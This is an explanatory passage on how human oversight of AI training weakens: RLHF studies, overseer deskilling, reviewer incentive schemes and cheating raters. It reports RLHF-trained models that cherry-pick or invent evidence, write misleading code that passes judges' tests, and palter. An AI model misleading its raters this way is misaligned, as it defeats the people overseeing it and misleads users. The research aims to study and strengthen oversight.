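The judges earned more when they were right. For each task, they assessed answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. For the first task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on human judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers.

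| Task | Judges' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 percentage points |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but people's approval of their answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. With only two options, random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the judges in the first row ended up doing worse than chance. The question-answering models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' simple tests despite being partly wrong.

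Other researchers cited this as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that reading in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training code had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. They estimate that this left 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable from the text the model saw. The reward model did not see the passage at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to argue well.

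Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still did not gain reward at the expense of accuracy. The change of model or of prompting must therefore have mattered too, although in their summary they attribute the effect entirely to the missing text.

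The critics re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part of the experiment with human judges. The training code had also cut about a third of the programming problems short. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result.

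Wen and colleagues reply there that popular training software often truncates text, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person without time to check a long source. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about overseers who cannot check an answer, but weaker evidence about companies that give their models and judges the full text.

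Chandna and colleagues accept the general worry, saying that training on human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead and that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. Newer experimental evidence comes from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent. On a set of marketplace scenarios, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Counting such phrases is a less direct test than asking people to spot wrong answers, but the results show that ratings and misleading language can rise together.

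### Skills that fade

People who check an AI's work usually do less of that work themselves. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) argues that this gradually weakens oversight, because people need practice to stay competent. Its example is a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing contracts drafted by AI, may lose the ability to notice a strategic omission.

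The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

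Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

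Other changes may explain some or all of it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work may have left doctors hurried or tired. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

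The study is also harder to interpret because doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with the tool on, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had it, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the tool helps, the lower rate suggests that the patients or the workload had changed. It could also mean that the doctors had begun to search less carefully whether the tool was on or off.

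In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret it more favourably, as skill reallocation. Doctors may practise detection less because the tool does it reliably, and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. This becomes unsafe if doctors cannot manage when the tool fails, so the letter recommends that they regularly work with the AI switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

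A newer trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of an AI tool. Among experienced doctors, 28.3 per cent of examinations found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before the tool was introduced, and 27.2 per cent did after it was removed. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the rise almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between the doctors. Some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

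AI may even help beginners to learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the independent work of six doctors after their training and found that those who had trained with AI did better. With so few doctors, individual talent could account for the difference.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Most people who oversee AI are more like the Polish doctors, because they work with it every day. For them, a temporary loss could last as long as they do the job.

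### What AI help can and cannot do

AI assistants could offset some of these weaknesses by pointing out errors that a person would miss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best measurements of such help, which come from medicine. A Swedish trial of breast screening randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard reading by two people or reading with AI support. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. It did not increase the number of cancers appearing between screenings, which would have suggested that readers were missing them. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of examinations while using AI, up from 31.9 per cent, but experienced doctors did not improve.

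AI has helped less with open-ended judgement. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of this. In it, doctors with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 76 per cent on written cases, and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model scored 92 per cent on its own, so the doctors who had it made little use of a better source of answers.

In other studies, doctors relied on AI too much. Readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI gave wrong suggestions, and wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez considers this evidence weaker than the evidence of benefit, because it comes from single studies or designs with important limitations.

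An assistant helps most when the person knows whom to believe in a disagreement. For GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the World Economic Forum article gives scores of about 65 per cent for human experts and about 94 per cent for the leading model of 2026. Suppose a reviewer and an assistant judge answers as right or wrong with those success rates, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 37 per cent of answers, and the assistant will be right in 89 per cent of those cases.

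If the reviewer settles disagreements no better than they judge answers alone, their accuracy rises from 65 to 85 per cent, a large gain but still below the assistant's own 94 per cent. A reviewer who always defers matches the assistant's accuracy but contributes nothing. Settling every disagreement correctly would raise accuracy to 98 per cent, so a person can add something valuable, but only by recognising the few cases in which the assistant is wrong. Even a reviewer who can do this will be less accurate if they and the assistant tend to make the same mistakes, because a shared mistake produces no disagreement.

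The physicists in *TheoPhysEval* could accept Astra's corrections because they knew enough to check their own work again. A rater outside the field would have had to take the same corrections on trust. An assistant trained on human approval may have learned to sound convincing when it is wrong, so such a rater could accept false corrections.

Medicine has another advantage over most oversight of AI, because laboratory tests and later illness often show who was right. A company can get a similar check by planting faults. Sánchez recommends measuring people's performance with and without AI help. For reviewers, some planted faults would need to be ones the AI assistant misses. Otherwise, a reviewer who simply agrees with a good assistant will look as competent as one who can judge the work.

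## Pay, effort and hidden test questions

Even a rested reviewer who knows the subject has to decide how carefully to check each item. Checking takes time and concentration, but the employer usually sees only the verdict, and an approval looks the same whether the reviewer read the answer closely or not at all. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent for effort that the principal cannot observe.

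The usual remedy is to pay for results, which works when results depend heavily on effort. But it is badly suited to checking a good AI system, because the results are nearly always right whether or not anyone checks them.

### When it pays to accept the AI's answer

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe the choice as a small calculation. A person can accept the AI's answer or work the problem out alone. Let $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ be the chances that the AI and the person are right. A correct answer earns $\gamma$, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and working alone takes effort worth $\lambda$. A person who weighs earnings against effort accepts the AI's answer whenever

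$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

Suppose people earn 6 pence for a correct answer, lose nothing for a wrong one, and value the effort of working out the answer at a penny. The effort is then worthwhile only if it raises their chance of being right by at least about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 90 per cent of the time therefore accepts the answer of an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, even if they have no bias and know exactly how accurate the AI is. The extra accuracy would earn them 0.9 pence, which is less than the penny at which they value the effort.

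Holstein and colleagues propose paying a bonus to people who solve a problem themselves and get it right. A bonus of $\lambda/P_H$, which is 1.1 pence in this example, exactly removes the advantage of accepting.

### Why better AI makes checking more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argued in 2025 that the problem grows as AI improves, and named it the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary from Wharton, their business school, explains that people who oversee a reliable system spend their effort on output that is almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. A company might rationally delay a better system, let the AI run unchecked and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and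 Zhao, 2025) derives a similar effect for investment projects, where better AI makes success more likely even when the worker shirks.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove the paradox formally in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI's suggestion is wrong with probability $p$. A reviewer chooses an effort $e$ between 0 and 1, at a cost $c(e)$, and notices and corrects a wrong suggestion with probability $q(e)$. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error, so its accuracy is $1-p(1-q(e))$.

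If pay rises in a straight line with accuracy and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, Yin and colleagues prove that expected pay must be at least $C/p$. The constant $C$ depends on how much effort the company wants. A simple case shows why. Let the chance of catching an error equal the effort, let effort cost $e^2/2$, and let the company pay $R$ for each correct output. The reviewer's expected payoff is

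$$R(1-p+pe) - \frac{e^2}{2}.$$

A little more effort adds $Rp$ per unit to expected pay and costs $e$ per unit, so the reviewer does best by choosing $e = Rp$. If the company wants reviewers to catch half of the errors, it needs $Rp = 0.5$.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct output | Average pay per task | Errors caught per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 5 |
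| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.5 |

The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per task in every row. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a reviewer who never checks still earns 49.50 per task, against 49.75 for one who catches half the errors, so the reviewer is paid almost entirely for the AI's accuracy. Verifying only a random sample doesn't help, because a company that verifies one output in ten must pay ten times as much for each one that is correct.

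The result depends on pay never falling below zero. In the 1 per cent case, a fine of 50 for each wrong output would motivate the reviewer just as well as a reward of 50 for each correct one, and the fines would average only 0.25 per task. But a reviewer who earned 0.375 per task, just enough to cover the effort and the average fine, would occasionally owe 50, and few contractors would agree to that.

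Yin and colleagues also prove that under any pay rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for reaching a target and pay for agreeing with other raters, expected pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer. For a risk-neutral reviewer, however, it is guaranteed to grow only in proportion to $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the error rate. As the error rate falls from 10 to 0.1 per cent, $1/p$ rises a hundredfold but $\log(1/p)$ only triples.

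This general result is also weaker than it sounds, because the proof requires a single pay rule to keep people working at every error rate. A company can avoid the growth in pay by rewriting the rule as its AI improves. Suppose the AI errs 1 per cent of the time, and the company pays only a bonus of 82 for each batch of 100 tasks without a mistake. In the simple case above, the reviewer's best effort is again about 0.5, but expected pay is about 0.50 per task instead of 49.75. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a bonus of 824 for each batch of 1,000 flawless tasks produces the same effort for the same average pay per task.

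Such a bonus has drawbacks. A reviewer who catches half of the errors would still lose it about 39 per cent of the time. The company would also have to know the right answer to every task in the batch, which would leave little need for a reviewer. So incentive collapse, as Yin and colleagues call the problem, is a serious objection to paying people per correct answer, but it is less clear that it applies to every possible contract.

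Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests a way to make checking cheaper without changing the form of pay. According to Wharton's summary, companies benefit when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI errs on 1 per cent of tasks, and all the errors fall within a recognisable tenth of the tasks. The error rate within that tenth is 10 per cent, so the company can pay 5 per correct output there and accept the rest unchecked. Its average cost per task falls from about 50 to about 0.5.

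### Planting the AI's mistakes

Yin and colleagues' own solution is to create errors for people to find. With probability $\rho$, the company turns a task into a sentinel task by showing a deliberately wrong AI suggestion, and pays a bonus $b$ if the reviewer corrects it. In the simple case, extra effort now adds $\rho b$ per unit to expected pay, so the reviewer chooses

$$e = \rho b.$$

Effort no longer depends on the AI's real error rate. With sentinels at a rate of 5 per cent and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5 whether the AI errs once in ten tasks or once in ten thousand. The expected bonus is $0.05 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ per task, and a reviewer who never checks earns no bonus. But if the AI's suggestion on an ordinary test question is correct, a reviewer can pass by clicking "accept" without checking.

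Besides the bonus, the company pays a fixed amount per task and has to construct the sentinels, and it learns nothing new from the sentinel tasks. Yin and colleagues calculate that the best bonus for a company that wants to estimate an average from the labels is $\sqrt{w_0}/\rho$, where $w_0$ is the fixed pay per task. With fixed pay of 0.25 and a 5 per cent sentinel rate, this gives the bonus of 10 used above, and the company spends as much on bonuses as on fixed pay.

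Sentinels also work when reviewers misjudge the AI. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show in a model that people who overrate an AI can reduce their effort so much that a more capable system produces worse joint results. At a pay rate of 50 per correct output, a reviewer who believes the AI errs 0.1 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 1 per cent, exerts an effort of 0.05 instead of 0.5. Under the sentinel scheme, effort stays at 0.5 as long as the reviewer believes what the company says about how many faults it plants.

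The most important assumption is that reviewers cannot recognise a sentinel. If they can, they will check the planted tasks and approve everything else without checking it. Partial recognition does less damage. A reviewer who thinks an ordinary task has a 4 per cent chance of being a sentinel, rather than 5 per cent, will put in an effort of 0.4.

Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to disguise the planted tasks. A company can reuse mistakes that its AI made and people later corrected, or it can insert an error into a correct suggestion. Real mistakes look natural, but the supply is limited, and mistakes from last year's model may not resemble those of this year's. Altered suggestions are easy to produce in bulk but harder to get right. If the correct figure is 100, a careful reviewer may reasonably accept 101, while 10,000 would reveal that the task is a test.

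In the model, effort is also the only limit on how well a reviewer performs. But a rater working outside their field may try hard and still miss a planted fault in a proof. If the company plants only faults that such a rater can find, the bonus rewards raters for looking for easy faults and does not help them find hard ones.

This work has not yet shown that real people respond as the formula predicts, though simulations support the statistics. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on data from an election survey and from protein research, with simulated reviewers who followed the model's own rule for choosing effort. The scheme cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80 per cent on the survey data and 70 per cent on the protein data. It still did better when the simulated reviewers made only 25 to 75 per cent of the expected effort. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous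 commands closely resembled a sentinel task without a bonus, and most of the testers failed it.

### Experiments with bonuses

Holstein and colleagues tested their bonus on 180 participants, who were asked to classify 30 distorted images within five minutes with an AI's advice. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 3 pence for each image they solved correctly themselves. A third earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 6 pence for each image they solved correctly themselves when the AI had reported low confidence. Participants in each group could earn at most £1.80.

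The targeted bonus significantly reduced overreliance on the AI and improved the joint human-AI results. The flat bonus led participants to pursue the extra money in ways that made them less accurate. However, even the targeted bonus doesn't pay anyone to catch mistakes the AI makes with confidence.

Bonuses for accuracy alone have done less. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who worked without AI help scored 68.9 per cent with a bonus and 67.3 per cent without one. Raters who had an assistant that searched for evidence scored 72.4 per cent with a bonus and 73.3 per cent without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The contracting paradox cannot explain the result for the unassisted raters, because they had no AI to rely on. Perhaps the bonus was too small, or knowledge limited them more than effort did. The unassisted raters did do better with a bonus on the items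 that the AI model had got wrong, which also tended to be harder for people.

In *Bias in the Loop*, a much larger study, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect, but participants engaged less and accepted more wrong figures when they had to do the extra work of correcting each error they flagged.

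That finding fits the effort models well, since requiring reviewers to correct the faults they find gives them more work for each one. A company that cannot afford large bonuses may catch more errors by letting reviewers flag them with one click and assigning somebody else to fix them.

### Golden questions for matters of preference

A sentinel task needs a clearly correct answer. When raters compare two chatbot responses, there is often no clearly correct choice, so a rater who disagrees with an expert may be careless or may just have different taste.

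Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how badly this hampers expert checks. Suppose a rater judges carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise tosses a coin. If $p$ is the share of people who would prefer answer A and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert prefers it, the rater and the expert agree with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\frac{1}{2}\right).$$

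On a pair where both probabilities are 60 per cent, a rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a rater who always tosses a coin. An employer would need several thousand such pairs to tell the two raters apart reliably. Where both probabilities are 90 per cent, the careful rater agrees 82 per cent of the time, and a few dozen pairs are enough.

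Liu and colleagues applied a best-case version of this reasoning to four real preference datasets. On three of them, an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels to judge one rater with reasonable confidence. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company wants a weekly check, it might as well pay the expert to do the labelling, though the expert's work would then need checking too.

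Companies can instead hide golden questions, items with a known answer, among the ordinary ones. A companion paper by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studies how well this works when raters adjust their behavior in response to the test. In its model, each rater chooses a level of commitment that the company cannot see. In one version, commitment is the probability of judging carefully instead of tossing a coin. In another, it multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a less committed rater's choices depend less on quality. The company estimates commitment from $n$ golden questions and pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the estimate reaches a pass mark.

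If raters never changed their behaviour, this test's error rate would fall exponentially as $n$ grew. But a more precise test also lets raters well above the pass mark ease off and still be almost certain of the bonus. Their effort therefore falls towards the mark, where the test has most trouble telling good work from bad.

Liu and colleagues compare the company's position with an ideal in which it could observe effort directly. They prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, within constant factors, where $n$ is the number of golden questions. This expression is 0.21 for 10 questions, 0.047 for 100 and 0.012 for 1,000. Leaving constant factors aside, a company that uses 100 golden questions would need about 320 to halve its shortfall.

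Paying raters in proportion to their average score on golden questions, without a pass mark, improves the rate to $1/n$, so doubling the number of questions halves the shortfall. Liu and colleagues point out that proportional pay, unlike a pass mark, doesn't guarantee the company control over how much effort raters choose.

According to the theory, a good golden question must have a highly certain answer, so that thoughtful raters with unusual taste don't fail it. It must also look like the ordinary items, so that raters don't save their effort for the test. Liu and colleagues find candidates by picking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that human experts then filter them. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's preferences matched the recorded labels for more than 90 per cent of the pairs in its most confident tenth. They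 recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions, because raters can defeat a small set more easily.

They then tried the idea on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Ninety raters each made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two answers each time. Two of the nine were test questions. Half of the raters saw these as real golden questions, while the other half saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction such as "Please select Response 1". Anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half of the base pay.

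| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven items: raters who passed | Raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real golden question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instruction to pick an answer | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated good raters from weaker ones somewhat better than instructions did, with a gap four points wider. But with 45 people in each half and seven items per person, that difference could easily be chance. The experiment also cannot show that offering a bonus made anyone work harder, because all of the raters could earn it.

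The seven other items also had fairly clear answers, because accuracy can't be measured meaningfully without them. So a company can use golden questions to find raters who don't read, but it learns less about how raters handle close comparisons, where a shared error can most easily reverse what a reward model learns. Choosing the questions with a reward model is also somewhat circular, because raters who share the model's mistakes will pass.

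### Asking the same question twice

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose a test that needs no known answers. The company shows a rater some items twice, at different points in the work, and counts how often the two labels match. A coin-tosser matches half of the time. A careful rater nearly always does, except for a small chance $\delta/2$ of changing their mind. For a rater who is careful with probability $\eta$, the probability of a match is

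$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful matches 95 per cent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 per cent of items matches 86 per cent. With about 90 repeated items, the company can tell the two apart with less than a 10 per cent chance of error either way. Differences in taste between the rater and an expert no longer matter, and the company saves the expert's fee, though it pays for 90 labels it already has.

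The weak point is the assumption that raters who want to save effort flip a coin. Real raters have easier methods, such as always picking the longer answer, and those who do this will make the same choice both times. Showing the two answers in the opposite order the second time would expose a rater who always picks the one on the left, but not one who always picks the longer one. A rater may also remember the item and repeat the earlier choice without thinking again.

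Honest people can fail the test as well. Ghafouri and colleagues' research on non-attitudes suggests that many raters have no settled preference on questions of harm or politics, which in this model means a large $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.5, a perfectly careful rater matches only 75 per cent of the time. With the usual $\delta$ of 0.1, the same score would suggest that the rater guessed at random on nearly half of the items. A company that dismisses such a rater or withholds a bonus is punishing them for having no firm opinion. It would do better to use test items on which most people have a firm opinion.

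### Reviewers on a salary

The people who read alerts about AI agents or approve a release are not usually paid per correct answer. They have jobs, colleagues and reputations, and some took the work because they worry about AI. Models of piecework may therefore seem barely relevant to them.

Reputation works much like pay as an incentive to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who gains if a task succeeds and loses if it fails, and the stakes need not be money. Its formula for the value of checking multiplies those stakes by the AI's error rate. Suppose a missed fault would do 100 units of damage to a reviewer's career, and the first minute of checking finds a tenth of all faults but takes effort equivalent to 0.3 units. At an error rate of 5 per cent, that minute is worth 0.5 units, so the reviewer spends it. At 1 per cent it is worth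 0.1, less than the effort, and if further minutes find even less, the reviewer does not check at all.

If AI systems take on work where a fault does ten times the damage, a tenfold fall in the error rate need not weaken a reviewer's motive to check carefully. But a reviewer can lose their job only once, no matter how much harm the fault does to others. Their loss also depends on someone discovering the fault and tracing it to them.

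Huang and colleagues find that workers can switch abruptly from checking to not checking, and that a small difference in their ability to spot errors can determine whether they check. This makes a decline in oversight hard to predict. A reviewer may keep checking conscientiously after several improvements in the AI, then stop after the next one.

A company that uses another AI to do the checking may see the same pattern. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts by a smaller model and could verify them by looking up nine lines of a company's statement. In 96 per cent of 120 reviews, it looked up all nine lines or none, and it switched from none to all when the stated error rate was somewhere between 2 and 5 per cent. In a related test, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it had looked up a line that exposed the error. The experiment involved no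 people, so it cannot show that human reviewers switch at a similar point.

The effect of conviction is more complicated because it depends on what the reviewer cares about. A reviewer who cares only about preventing harm has less reason to make an effort as errors become rarer, much like one who works for a bonus, because each check can be expected to prevent less harm. But if a reviewer takes pride in careful work, and each unit of effort brings satisfaction worth $v$ whatever the check turns up, then the best level of effort in the simple case is $v$, regardless of the AI's error rate.

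In its summary, Wharton tells managers that "professional norms alone are not enough" to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That advice comes from an economic model, and there is little direct evidence about salaried overseers to test it against. Most incentive experiments recruit people who do small paid tasks online. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews only monetary incentives for such workers and excludes studies that relied solely on employees or students.

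The limited evidence gives some reason to doubt that pride will last. Holstein and colleagues cite a study in which working with AI improved people's performance but could undermine their interest in the task. Planted faults might make this worse. If they make up 5 per cent of suggestions and the real error rate is 0.1 per cent, the company planted about 98 per cent of the wrong suggestions. The university tutors who oversaw an AI assistant already doubted that their work mattered, even though they were reviewing real conversations.

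Distrust of the AI may be a more dependable motive. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by the economist Susan Athey in which people try harder when they dislike what the AI will do if they pay no attention, so the best design is sometimes an AI whose choices conflict with its overseer's preferences. Beck and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. They surveyed participants' attitudes to AI and automation at least a week before the task, and these attitudes predicted performance better than any other characteristic they measured. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate, while enthusiasts accepted too many wrong suggestions.

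An employer could use this when hiring reviewers, without paying bonuses. But each participant in Beck and colleagues' study reviewed only ten suggestions. Yu and colleagues' code reviewers grew more lenient towards AI code over time, so a sceptic may become less sceptical after a year of seeing the AI get things right.

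## Raters who cheat, collude or sabotage

Raters who make too little effort still submit their own opinion, but others submit gibberish, pass off a chatbot's opinion as theirs, or deliberately choose the worse answer. Companies often look for these cheaters by comparing raters with one another. This works when a few cheat separately, but can fail badly when many cheat in the same way.

### Spam in work for Google

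Scale AI supplies AI developers with labelled data, much of it from freelancers on its platforms Remotasks and Outlier. It was supposed to recruit specialists to train Google's AI systems for a programme called "Bulba Experts". Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a June 2025 investigation of the programme by the magazine Inc., which drew on internal documents and former contractors.

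Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said many spammers still got paid because there were too many to catch. Some who were caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former queue manager said Scale once "dumped 800 spammers" into one team, where they spammed every task. Clients asked for people with particular degrees, but the same manager said nobody verified the degrees.

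Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, the company told staff to reject or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a ban shuts out honest people who live there, and cheaters can get round it with a VPN.

Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to detect and remove spam before customers received anything. Its reply and the contractors' accounts may both be largely true, since gibberish is easy to filter out, but plausible errors from someone posing as an expert take another expert to notice. Landymore gives no figure for how much spam Scale removed or how much reached Google, and only speculates that some of it might explain the mistakes in Google's AI search summaries.

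### Raters who ask a chatbot

Two reports by the news site 404 Media describe similar problems among OpenAI's contractors. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of them read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and critique several possible replies. One aim is to make ChatGPT less inclined to flatter users. If a contractor lets a chatbot write the critique, the chatbot's own habits can go back into training as if a person had approved them.

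A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for doing this. One said that people use AI and lose their jobs for it "all the time". Another, who showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, said they had "needed a little boost" and took no joy in the work. Cox gives no count of dismissals, but an internal document indicates that the projects can include more than 10,000 contractors.

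Instructions for some contractors who review others' work forbid them to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because such tools "are not reliable". They must instead judge the overall pattern, including repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Scale had taken the opposite approach in the Bulba programme, advising supervisors to check entries with a detector called ZeroGPT.

OpenAI's reviewers also must not tell contractors why they are suspected of using AI, since that would help people hide it. The rule makes sense for catching cheats, but it gives an honest contractor who writes like a chatbot little chance to answer the charge.

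Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting violations, and that it removes people as soon as it confirms they broke the rule.

Employers may catch only the least careful cheaters. A forum discussion that the user Infrapink started in mid-2026 reproduces press interviews with two AI training workers under the pseudonyms Alice and Bob. Alice felt no guilt about using ChatGPT and said that "only the sloppiest of users" get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Bob illicitly used AI at Outlier, then was promoted to a job that included catching others doing the same. He searched screenshots of workers' desktops for evidence, while management wavered between tolerating AI and banning it.

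### How many online workers use AI

No one seems to have published a measurement of AI use among the raters who train commercial models. The closest figures come from people who write text for researchers on the same kind of online platform.

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), researchers in Lausanne asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They used known human and AI summaries to help identify which of the workers' summaries a language model had written. Only 44 workers took part, according to *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets*. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) looked for obvious signs of AI-written answers in its team's own studies, such as an answer that began "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

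*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* recorded keystrokes on Prolific, flagged people who had pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, and checked each case by hand. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring study of 13 survey companies, but Prolific paid for that study, which used Prolific's own detection tool.

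| Study | Responses examined | Share with signs of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* | 46 summaries | 33–46% |
| *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution* | The team's own online studies | Up to 45% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | 928 participants in three studies, 2025 | About 9%, including other outsourcing |
| Retraction Watch | About 4,800 responses from 12 companies | Under 1% |
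| Retraction Watch | 400 responses from a 13th company | About 16% |

These studies differ in platform, task, year and method, so the table cannot show whether AI use is rising. The 2023 sample was tiny, and "up to 45 per cent" is the highest result from one laboratory. The keystroke study gives the most reliable figure, but it could have missed people who retyped a chatbot's answer. Forbidding workers to use AI does not stop all of them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution* cites an experiment in which up to 24 per cent of workers used a language model despite being explicitly asked not to.

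Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. This figure counts researchers who have met the problem at least once, so it is weak evidence of how many workers cause it. Most of the 44 had expected the problem, but six of them still kept the suspect answers in their data without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

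Cheating is harder to detect when raters choose between two chatbot answers than when they write text themselves. A rater can ask a chatbot which answer is better and then click on it, which leaves no odd phrases or missing keystrokes to notice. An unusually fast response may be the only clue, and a rater can avoid giving it by waiting before clicking.

Quality tests may not catch raters who use AI. In the keystroke study, participants who probably used AI outperformed the others by as much as 1.5 standard deviations. A rater with a good chatbot may likewise pass a company's golden questions more easily than an honest rater.

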